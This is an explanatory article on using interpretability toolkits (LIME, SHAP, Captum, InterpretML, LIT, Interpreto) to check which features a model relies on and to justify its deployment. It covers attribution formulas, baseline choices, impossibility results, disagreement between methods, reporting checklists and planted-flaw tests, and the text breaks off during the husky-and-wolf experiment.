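# Using interpretability toolkits to check what a model relies on and to justify its deployment

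## What interpretability toolkits produce and how developers check a model with them

An interpretability toolkit is a software library that calculates how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. Developers use these libraries while building a model to see whether it works for the reasons they intended. Later, they show charts of the results to stakeholders to justify deploying the model. Stakeholders are people with a say or an interest in that decision, such as managers, domain experts, validators, regulators or clients. Either use can fail without the other, since developers can overlook a fault, and a persuasive chart can lead stakeholders to accept a model that shouldn't be deployed.

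A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs the function on many examples paired with correct answers, called labels, and adjusts the parameters until the outputs are close to the labels. Developers usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They also hold back some of the data to measure accuracy on examples not used in training. A feature is an input, or part of one, that the model can use, such as a borrower's age, a word in a review, or a patch of an image.

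A model can score well on held-back data while relying on features unrelated to its task. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to sort internet newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94% of the held-back posts right. When they examined individual predictions, they found that the classifier was relying on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task, is called a spurious signal, or shortcut. The held-back posts came from the same collection and had the same word patterns, so measuring accuracy on them could not reveal the problem.

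A model relies on a feature if changing the feature changes the prediction. Interpretability toolkits give developers two ways to find out what a model relies on.

### Glass-box models and post-hoc explanations

A developer can build a model simple enough to read directly. Such a model is transparent by design and is called a glass-box model. If nobody can read the model directly, the developer can compute an explanation after training, called a post-hoc explanation. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between these two approaches.

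The Python package InterpretML offers both, and its main contribution is a glass-box model called the Explainable Boosting Machine. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give its form as

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted outcome, $g$ is a link function that converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ is a term for a pair of features that act together. The training algorithm cycles through the features one at a time, in very small steps, so that their order does not matter. To make a prediction, the model looks up one number for each feature and pair, adds them to $\beta_0$, and converts the total to the predicted outcome. A developer can therefore plot the curve for age and see the whole effect of age, except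 for any pair terms that include age, whereas a post-hoc method would give her an estimate of that effect.

On tabular data, a model can be readable without losing much accuracy. Nori and colleagues compared the Explainable Boosting Machine with XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, on five datasets using AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. At spotting fraud in 284,807 card transactions, the Explainable Boosting Machine scored 0.975 and XGBoost scored 0.981. On heart disease it scored higher than XGBoost, 0.916 to 0.870, but that gap is weak evidence because the dataset had only 303 patients. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) still presents the Explainable Boosting Machine as a leading glass-box model, with InterpretML as the package that supplies it.

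A glass-box model can learn a shortcut like any other model, but developers can then see the shortcut as a labelled curve. The approach suits data with named columns, but ten thousand curves, one for each pixel in an image, would not be useful. For images, text and most neural networks, developers use post-hoc explanations instead.

Explanations can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the whole model. Some methods are model-agnostic, meaning they only need to run the model and read its output, while others use the internals of one type of model. By far the most common output is an attribution, which divides a prediction among the features by giving each one a score.

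### What each library returns

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, works on any classifier. To explain one prediction, it makes altered copies of the input, with some words deleted or some image patches greyed out, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, using a limited number of features and giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the attribution. In 2016, explaining one prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network. The choice of what to alter limits what LIME can reveal. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that greying out patches can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because no particular patch is responsible for the label.

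*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which returns a base value and one score per feature for a given prediction. The base value is the average prediction, which is what a person would predict without knowing any of the features. Adding the scores to it gives the model's actual output. The SHAP library computes the scores differently for different kinds of model. Kernel SHAP works on any model and is essentially LIME's regression with different weights, which Lundberg and Lee derived so that the regression produces Shapley values. A faster routine computes exact scores for ensembles of decision trees. Another approximates the scores for neural networks; SHAP's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists support for TensorFlow and Keras models and preliminary support for PyTorch.

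Developers who work in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks, tend to use Captum. Like the other toolkits, it attributes an output to the input features. In *Captum*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) also describe attributing the output to the neurons of a hidden layer and attributing a single neuron's activity to the inputs. Captum includes two scores for evaluating attributions. Infidelity compares the change in output that an attribution implies with the actual change when the input shifts. Maximum sensitivity measures how much the attribution changes when the input changes very slightly.

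The Learning Interpretability Tool, or LIT, is a browser interface with a data table, heatmaps over words, accuracy figures for subgroups and an editor for changing examples. Google researchers first released it for language models, and *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) shows it working on classifiers, text generators and models that match pronouns to people. It can load two models side by side. At its release, the interface could handle about 10,000 examples at once.

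*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer, narrower toolkit for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, that are in the format of the Hugging Face model hub. Interpreto offers ten attribution methods and can score tokens (the words and word pieces into which a model splits text), whole words or sentences. When a model generates text, every output token is a separate prediction, so the user picks one and sees which inputs influenced it. Interpreto also produces concept explanations. It collects the network's internal activity over a dataset, finds recurring patterns in it, labels them, and estimates how much each pattern matters to the predictions.

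SHAP and Captum are both actively maintained. SHAP's *Release notes* list version 0.51.0 in March 2026 and version 0.52.0 on 28 May 2026. The piwheels page *captum* dates Captum 0.9.0 to 17 April 2026, a year after the previous release. However, PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* marks Captum Insights, the interactive viewer, as retired and unsupported after version 0.8.0. InterpretML, LIT and Interpreto all include LIME's method.

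### The two formulas behind most of the scores

An attribution needs a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs to compare the prediction with. For an image, the baseline might be a black picture, and for a table of borrowers, it might be a sample of other borrowers. An attribution also needs a value function, which is a rule for what the model would predict if only some of the features were known.

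The Shapley value dates from 1953, when Lloyd Shapley proposed it as a way to split the winnings of a team among its players. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features. $S$ is any group of features that leaves out feature $i$, and $|S|$ is its size. The exclamation mark means factorial, so $3!$ is $3 \times 2 \times 1$. The value function $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is therefore the change in the prediction from adding feature $i$ to $S$.

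The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are revealed one at a time in random order. So the Shapley value is the average change that feature $i$ causes, over every order in which the features could be revealed. The scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction.

Lundberg and Lee show that when a model is a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. A borrower of average age gets a score of zero for age, however large the weight on age is. The score is meaningful only relative to a baseline, which here is the feature's average value.

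Exact calculation requires the value function for every possible group of features, and $d$ features form $2^d$ groups. Twenty features give more than a million groups, and Sarpong and Commey treat anything beyond that as generally infeasible. Libraries therefore use sampling, or shortcuts that work for particular models such as decision trees.

Neural networks allow a different route, because a developer can calculate their gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. The gradient at the input itself can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a method based on it would give the only feature no credit at all. Their remedy, integrated gradients,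 adds up the gradients along the whole way from baseline to input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network, $x$ is the input, $x_i$ is the input's $i$-th feature, and $x'$ is the baseline. The variable $\alpha$ marks the position on the straight line from the baseline ($\alpha = 0$) to the input ($\alpha = 1$). The fraction after the integral sign is the gradient with respect to feature $i$ at that position. In the one-feature network, the gradient is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is one half and the distance from baseline to input is 2, so the feature gets its full credit of 1.

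These scores also add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, which gives developers a simple test of the arithmetic. The computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right figure, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. Captum reports the remaining error as the "convergence delta", and the user should add steps if it is large. A small delta shows that the sum is accurate, but not that the baseline was a sensible choice.

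### The check in five steps

The papers behind the libraries each show pieces of a procedure that, put together, has five steps.

1. Write down the expected features before looking at any attribution. People can find a story for almost any chart once they have seen it, so the expectation has to come first and has to be specific enough to fail. "The model should use medically relevant areas" is too loose. "On scans with a visible lesion, the lesion gets the largest score" can turn out false. A domain expert is often the right person to write it.

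2. Compute attributions on chosen examples and at successive training checkpoints. The examples should include mistakes and small subgroups as well as typical cases. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a companion to LIME that selects a small, varied set of predictions for a person to read, because nobody reads thousands. The checkpoints show when a reliance appeared, provided that the examples and the baseline stay the same throughout. LIT is a poor fit for watching a training run as it happens, as Tenney and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer can load two saved checkpoints and compare them side by side. With SHAP or Captum the usual approach is a short script that runs on each checkpoint.

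3. Compare the scores with the expectation. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. They expected atoms with different neighbours to receive different scores, and several atoms in the same molecule received identical ones. The cause was a flaw in the architecture: the network did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, they found that the name "charles" pushed the prediction towards yes/no. A match with the expectation is weaker evidence than a mismatch. Poché and colleagues sketch a case in which a developer debugs an emotion classifier. The highlighted words look plausible, yet the predictions are often wrong, because two data sources number the emotions differently. Word scores alone would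 not have led the developer to that.

4. Confirm with an intervention check. This means changing or removing the feature, or retraining the model without it, and seeing whether the prediction or the accuracy changes. Tenney and colleagues took the film review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", which their model correctly called negative. The heatmap pointed to "not" and "ultimate". They deleted "not", and the prediction became strongly positive. They put "worst" in place of "ultimate", and it became mildly positive. Both words did matter. Bodria and colleagues describe a version for whole datasets, in which the tester removes features in order of their scores and records how far the model's performance falls.

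5. Record the result for stakeholders. The record should hold the expectation as first written, the examples and how the developer chose them, the scores, the outcome of the intervention, and any expectation that failed. It also needs the settings. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them, built around choices such as the value function and the baseline. Software versions belong in the record too. SHAP's release notes for March 2025 include a fix for incorrect scores on tree models when data were missing, so a chart from an older version may simply be wrong.

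The fourth step gives the strongest evidence because it tests reliance directly, whereas an attribution estimates it. But greying out part of a picture can create an image unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may then drop only because the input is strange. Replacing a feature with a realistic alternative is safer than blanking it out. Retraining without the feature avoids strange inputs altogether, but it requires a new training run and tests whether a model could do without the feature, which the existing model may still depend on.

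### A worked example

Take a classifier that reads medical scans and outputs a score for disease. Suppose its behaviour comes down to

$$f = 0.1 + 0.2L + 0.5T + 0.1LT$$

where $L$ is 1 if the scan shows a visible lesion and 0 if not, and $T$ is 1 if the scan carries a printed hospital tag and 0 if not. A tag like this can easily become a shortcut. If one hospital treats the sickest patients and tags its scans, the tag predicts disease in the training data. A real network would never come with such a tidy formula, and the developer would know only its outputs:

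| Scan | Score |
|---|---|
| No lesion, no tag | 0.1 |
| Lesion only | 0.3 |
| Tag only | 0.6 |
| Lesion and tag | 0.9 |

The developer writes down that the lesion should contribute most to the score. She then takes a scan with both features, which scores 0.9, and a baseline scan with neither, which scores 0.1. This leaves a difference of 0.8 to divide between the two features.

Two features can be added in two orders. Adding the lesion first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.2. Adding it after the tag raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9, a gain of 0.3. The lesion's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.25. The tag adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.55. The two values sum to 0.8, as they must, because adding both features raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9. Integrated gradients give the same values here if $L$ and $T$ vary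 smoothly between 0 and 1, although the two methods do not agree on every function.

The expectation fails, because the tag gets more than twice as much credit as the lesion. Suppose the developer also kept an early checkpoint, at which the score was $0.1 + 0.3L + 0.1T$. There the lesion gets 0.3 and the tag gets 0.1, so she now knows that the model came to rely mainly on the shortcut later in training.

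She then intervenes by removing the tag from the scan and leaving the lesion, and the score drops from 0.9 to 0.3. If the clinic treats 0.5 as the cut-off for disease, the model now classifies a patient with a visible lesion as healthy just because the scan came from a hospital that prints no tags. It also makes the opposite error, since a scan with a tag and no lesion scores 0.6. The drop of 0.6 is slightly larger than the tag's attribution of 0.55, but both figures are correct. The last term of the formula, $0.1LT$, needs both features, so removing the tag removes the whole term, whereas the Shapley value splits it evenly between the two.

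A different baseline would have hidden the fault. If she had compared the scan with a healthy one from the same hospital that also had the tag, the lesion would have received the full 0.3-point difference and the tag none of it, so the result would have met her expectation. The intervention would still have revealed the fault, because removing the tag lowers the score regardless of the baseline.

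### Trust and warranted trust

The developer can now show the toolkit's output to her stakeholders, and what they do with it depends on how they interpret it. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. A doctor reading one scan needs the first kind of trust, but a hospital manager deciding whether to install the system needs the second, which a handful of well-explained scans may not be enough to support.

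Both are states of mind, and neither guarantees anything about the model. Trust is warranted when it rises for a reliable model and falls for an unreliable one. The chart with the same-hospital baseline would probably raise the manager's trust in the scan classifier, and that trust would be unwarranted. The chart with the tag at 0.55 ought to lower it. A developer therefore cannot judge an explanation by how much it reassures people. She would have to show them the same kind of chart for a sound model and a faulty one, and see whether they trust the faulty one less.

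## What the mathematics lets an attribution score prove

The scan classifier got two different attributions for the same scan, one for each baseline, and both were calculated correctly. How much the developer can conclude from a score depends on choices, such as the baseline, that the chart rarely shows. Researchers have proved that some questions cannot be answered reliably from the score alone.

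### Five choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey trace additive attributions (those whose scores are meant to add up to the prediction) to five choices: the baseline, the path, the perturbation distribution, the conservation rule and the value function. Each method uses some of these.

The baseline can change a score's sign. If a credit model multiplies income by a positive weight, an income of 50,000 gets a positive score against a baseline of zero and a negative score against a baseline of 60,000, the average income. Sarpong and Commey consider baseline dependence a fault only when someone conceals the baseline or presents the result as the only possible one.

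Integrated gradients scores can depend on the path from baseline to input, which is normally a straight line. On the first scan classifier, $f = 0.1 + 0.2L + 0.5T + 0.1LT$, the straight line gave the lesion 0.25 and the tag 0.55. Adding the lesion before the tag gives 0.20 and 0.60, and the reverse order gives 0.30 and 0.50. Each pair adds up to 0.8, so checking the total cannot distinguish between them.

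Methods such as LIME generate altered copies of an input using a perturbation distribution, which determines how the copies differ from the original and by how much. If a credit model's output barely changes for incomes near a borrower's but jumps at 5,000 above it, small alterations give income a score near zero and larger ones give it a positive score.

Some attribution methods pass a score backwards through a neural network, layer by layer, using a conservation rule to divide each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it while keeping the total the same. With some of these rules, two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores, because the rule depends on how the network is wired.

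### What it means for a feature to be unknown

The value function is often the most important choice for Shapley-based scores. The marginal value function fills in unknown features with values from other cases, regardless of the known features, while the conditional value function uses values that are typical given the known features.

Take a second scan classifier that ignores the hospital tag altogether:

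$$f = 0.1 + 0.8L$$

Suppose that half of all scans show a lesion, half carry a tag, and the two are both present or both absent in 90% of scans. The model gives a score of 0.9 to a scan with both, and its average score is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.4 to divide between the lesion and the tag.

| Known features | Marginal prediction | Conditional prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
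| Lesion only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tag only | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Lesion and tag | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The two columns differ only in the row where just the tag is known. The marginal choice still uses a 50% chance of a lesion there. The conditional choice uses 90%, the share of tagged scans that show a lesion, which gives $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82$.

With the marginal choice, the lesion adds 0.40 whether it comes first or second and the tag adds nothing, so the scores are 0.40 and 0. With the conditional choice, the lesion adds 0.40 if it comes first but only 0.08 after the tag, for an average of 0.24. The tag adds 0.32 if it comes first and nothing after the lesion, for an average of 0.16, which is 40% of the total credit even though the model never uses the tag.

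A developer checking for shortcuts could reject a sound model because of that 0.16. The conditional score can also hide a real shortcut. If lesion and tag agreed in every scan, both features would score 0.20 whether the model used only the lesion or only the tag. Conditional scores describe what the features reveal about the prediction, which is useful for finding proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for race. Reliance concerns what happens when a feature changes, and marginal scores come closer to measuring that.

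But the marginal choice has its own drawback. To calculate the lesion's score, the software pairs lesions with tags drawn at random, so half of its composite scans show a lesion without a tag, a combination that makes up 5% of real scans. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give a more extreme example, a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. Changing one column on its own creates rows that cannot exist, and because the model was never trained on such rows, its output on them is unreliable. They cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the composites, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22.

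Developers may not know whether they are using the conditional or the marginal version. The paper that introduced SHAP defines the conditional version, but Kernel SHAP estimates it as if the features were independent, which in practice gives the marginal version. For tree models on tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the marginal version by default and discussing the conditional one where features are inherently linked.

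### Objections to Shapley values as a measure of importance

Kumar and colleagues also object that the scores depend on which columns the developer counts as features. Suppose the scan data gain a second column that repeats the tag, such as a hospital code, while the classifier still uses only the lesion. By their formula for duplicated features, the lesion's conditional score falls from 0.24 to about 0.19, and the two tag columns get about 0.11 each. Together, the tag columns now score higher than the only feature the model uses. Kumar and colleagues note that if a sensitive feature has a perfect stand-in, two fairness audits of the same function can give different figures depending on whether the stand-in counts as a separate feature.

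A second objection applies even when all features are independent. Shapley values suit models that add up separate contributions. Kumar and colleagues show that when a model instead multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. If a model multiplies two such features with values 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. The scores are the same when both values are 1, although a small change to the second feature affects the prediction ten times as much when the first is 10.

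They also question the comparison with an average. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and the average prediction may not be an outcome that anyone had in mind. The second scan classifier, for example, has an average score of 0.5, but every scan gets either 0.1 or 0.9.

Finally, a positive score does not mean that raising the feature raises the prediction. Their example is $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0. At $x = 1$ the prediction is 2, so the feature gets a score of +2. But the curve peaks at $x = 1$, so moving $x$ in either direction lowers the prediction.

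### The impossibility theorem

That last example concerns one function, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves a general result.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and the marginal version of SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version of SHAP but do not prove it. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients.

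It also requires a rich class of models. For any behaviour the developer has in mind near the input, the class must include models that behave that way there and are made of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, meet this condition, but linear models do not. The feature must take more than a few values, which excludes the yes-or-no lesion and tag features. The baseline must include at least one case, such as a training example, from outside the neighbourhood of the input.

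Suppose a developer wants to know whether a small change in a feature would change the prediction. She may use any rule she likes, but the rule can draw only on the attribution for one input. Its sensitivity is the probability that it raises an alarm for a model that does respond to the feature. Its specificity is the probability that it stays silent for a model that does not. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all models of the relevant kind. The theorem states that

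$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin and ignoring the attribution gives the right answer half the time for responsive models and half the time for unresponsive ones. That already reaches the limit, which is what "no better than random guessing" means. A rule that catches every responsive model at least 90% of the time must also raise a false alarm at least 90% of the time for at least one unresponsive model.

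The idea of the proof fits in a small example. A credit model uses only income, the applicant earns 50,000, and the baseline consists of two borrowers who earn 20,000 and 80,000. With a single feature, completeness forces the score to equal the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction for the two borrowers. Now compare two models:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
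| 45,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 55,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 80,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Between these points, both models follow straight lines. Each gives income a score of $0.5 - (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0$, but around the applicant's income Model A is flat while Model B rises steeply. Any rule that uses only the score must treat them alike, so it is wrong about one of them. The construction also works for scores other than zero, because bending a model far from the applicant changes the baseline average. This can move the score to any desired number without changing the model's behaviour near 50,000. Linearity extends the construction to many features, since a model can be the sum of one such function per feature.

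This theorem covers only complete and linear methods, considers one input at a time, and concerns the worst case. It does not imply that half of all attributions are wrong. Surveys tend to overstate the result. Sarpong and Commey, for example, paraphrase it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties, so disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

Some questions about a model can still be answered using attribution scores. For a linear model, all the common methods recover the model's behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently small change in a feature, the plain gradient can distinguish responsive models from unresponsive ones without error, while methods that are both complete and linear still cannot. A developer who knows more about the model's shape may be able to rule out the cases in which attribution fails.

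Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived models. The first is the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, with a suitable baseline, the score and the true slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models. For the second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved single features by up to 10% of their range, and compared the model's response with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks but not on images. The image results are less relevant to a developer's check, because each feature was a single pixel and she would look at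 a whole region, such as a tag.

Impossibility results do not seem to require a complicated model either. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a separate one for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that score groups of features together. For the scans, such a method would give the lesion and tag one combined score, which avoids dividing credit falsely between them but cannot show which of the two the model uses.

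### When methods disagree

Developers who run several methods to get round these problems may find that the methods disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the numbers did, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

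Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods, using four datasets and six kinds of model. One dataset listed seven features of criminal defendants, whom the COMPAS risk-scoring system had rated high or low risk. For a neural network trained on this dataset, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news text, most pairs agreed on the positions of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

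Some pairs of methods did agree. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Both used the same large image segments as features, and Kernel SHAP is a reweighted form of LIME. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001. These figures are roughly what the mathematics would lead us to expect. SmoothGrad estimates slopes, while integrated gradients multiplies average slopes by the distance from a baseline, so there is little reason for the two to rank features alike. Disagreement therefore does not prove that either method has failed, and agreement between closely related methods is only weak evidence that their scores are right.

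How people settle a disagreement between explanations matters more for deployment. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants (12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews) pairs of conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, in 7.0%. The most common reason, at 33%, was that one method was better in general, for example because its paper was newer or its theory stronger. The next most common, at 32%, was that one explanation matched the participant's intuition.

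Choosing a method by intuition defeats the purpose of the check. If a developer writes down that the lesion should matter most, runs six methods and keeps the one that agrees, she has made it almost impossible for her expectation to fail. She should choose the method before she sees the scores. If two methods still conflict, Sarpong and Commey suggest confirming that both explain the same output using the same features, comparing their value functions and baselines, and measuring the approximation error of each. The disagreement should be treated as real only if it remains after these checks.

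### Testing reliance directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model instead of computing an attribution. To test whether the model responds to a feature within some range, the developer draws random values from that range, puts each into the input, and concludes that the model responds if the output changes. This test never gives a false positive, because the output doesn't change if the model ignores the feature. If the model does respond, and each draw has probability $p$ of revealing it, then the probability that $n$ draws all fail to reveal it is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.1$, 22 draws detect the response about 90% of the time.

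The method needs a limit on how fast the output can change, since otherwise the model could respond only in a range too narrow for any draw to hit. The impossibility proof for SHAP and integrated gradients still holds when such a limit is assumed. The method's drawback is that the number of model runs grows exponentially with the number of features tested together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, for feature changes of 5% and output changes above 1%. A developer with a specific suspicion needs few runs. If she suspects one tag on one scan, she can remove the tag and run the model once.

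One scan cannot represent a whole population of patients, so she needs a statistical test. She could swap the tags on a random sample of scans and count how many predictions change by more than a margin fixed in advance. If 1% of all scans were affected, there would be only about a 5% chance that a sample of 300 included none of them. Finding no such change in 300 scans is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1% depend on the tag in this way, provided the swapped scans still look realistic.

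Another statistical approach tests the attribution itself. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the tester masks the features with the highest scores, trains a new model on what remains, and measures the loss of accuracy. The tester then repeats this with the same number of randomly chosen features as a control. But a feature with a close duplicate may look unimportant, because the new model can switch to the duplicate.

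### Comparing the model with an additive one

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, propose a warning sign that takes less work to check. They prove that conditional SHAP values can answer every question about a class of models only if those models contain no interactions between features. When features do interact, SHAP divides the joint effect equally among them, and the scores no longer show that there was one. They suggest training a generalized additive model, a glass-box model with one curve per feature, on the same data. A developer can generally trust SHAP on that dataset if the additive model matches the black box's accuracy, but should be wary if it falls short.

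The gap between the neural network and the additive model was moderate in one test and very large in another. On forest cover data, the neural network predicted the type of tree with 80.4% accuracy and the additive model with 72.4%. Altitude and soil type overlap, and a model that allowed for a few joint effects reached 82.2%. On photographs of 200 bird species, a standard image network scored 65.0% and an additive model built from separate image patches scored 33.2%. Letting groups of nine neighbouring patches act together raised that only to 46.8%. SHAP charts for image classifiers like this one probably leave out much of what the network does, although Enouen and Liu accept that part of the gap may exist because nobody has yet learned to train additive models well.

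Finding that an additive model matches the classifier proves less than finding a gap between them. The classifier $f = 0.1 + 0.8L$ is additive, so an additive model can copy it perfectly, yet conditional SHAP gives the unused tag 0.16. This is consistent with Enouen and Liu's theorems, under which SHAP cannot faithfully represent some additive models when features are correlated.

Models with equal accuracy can also rely on different features. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained several additive models on the COMPAS data and found that, among models of similar accuracy, one showed almost no effect of race and another showed a strong one. They warn that when a model favours a few strong features, the effect of race can be absorbed into the curves of features that correlate with it, where a reader would not notice it. So the additive model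 may match the black box's accuracy while relying on different features. A stricter test, which Enouen and Liu also mention, is to train the additive model to reproduce the black box's predictions. If it succeeds, the developer has good reason to deploy the additive model instead.

### Reporting the choices

None of these tests helps a stakeholder who sees a bar chart without knowing how the developer made it. Sarpong and Commey published a checklist in July 2026 that addresses this problem. Here are its ten items, filled in for a hypothetical report on the second scan classifier.

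| Item | What to report | Scan classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training context and output explained | Disease score, before the cut-off |
| 2 | Features and how the chart displays them | Lesion and tag, signed scores |
| 3 | Baseline | All training scans |
| 4 | Value function or perturbation distribution | Marginal |
| 5 | Path or sampling design | All four combinations of known features |
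| 6 | Mathematical properties that hold | Complete and linear |
| 7 | Approximation error and random seeds | Exact calculation, no sampling |
| 8 | Sanity check | Scores change when the model's weights are randomized |
| 9 | Tests of faithfulness and stability | Infidelity and maximum sensitivity |
| 10 | Known ways the method can fail here | Lesion and tag agree in 90% of scans |

The fourth and tenth items would help a validator of this model the most. If the developer had used the conditional value function, these items would show why an unused tag has a score of 0.16. In Sarpong and Commey's example, a credit-risk model with 14 features, the tenth item gives the correlation between income and debt-to-income ratio, 0.71, and includes a warning that the scores understate their joint effect.

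Sarpong and Commey's checklist is a proposal with no official standing. It also has two gaps for someone deciding whether to deploy a model. No item covers what the developer expected before she saw the scores. The general test of faithfulness also need not involve the feature that worries the stakeholder, so a developer could complete all ten items without removing the tag from a scan.

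## Tests on models with a known flaw

A developer can test whether a model relies on a tag in a scan by removing the tag, but she learns nothing about features she didn't think to remove. Nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary neural network relies on, so if her charts show nothing suspicious, she cannot tell whether the model is sound or the method missed a flaw. Researchers address this problem with planted-flaw tests, in which they give a model a known flaw and see whether a tool, or a person using the tool, finds it.

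Researchers usually plant the flaw in the training data, for example by pasting a tag onto every image of one class. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, favour this approach because it produces a model that makes correct predictions for the wrong reasons. Scrambling a model's weights would also break it, but the resulting wrong predictions would show up in an ordinary accuracy test. Researchers also have to verify that the model learned the planted signal, since it may have found an easier rule. They can, for example, run it on the original data, where its accuracy should drop substantially if it relies on the signal.

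### The husky-and-wolf experiment

An experiment in the 2016 paper that introduced LIME did much to encourage the belief that explanations expose bad models. Ribeiro and colleagues used 20 photographs to train a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They deliberately chose photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same predictions with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned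 snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

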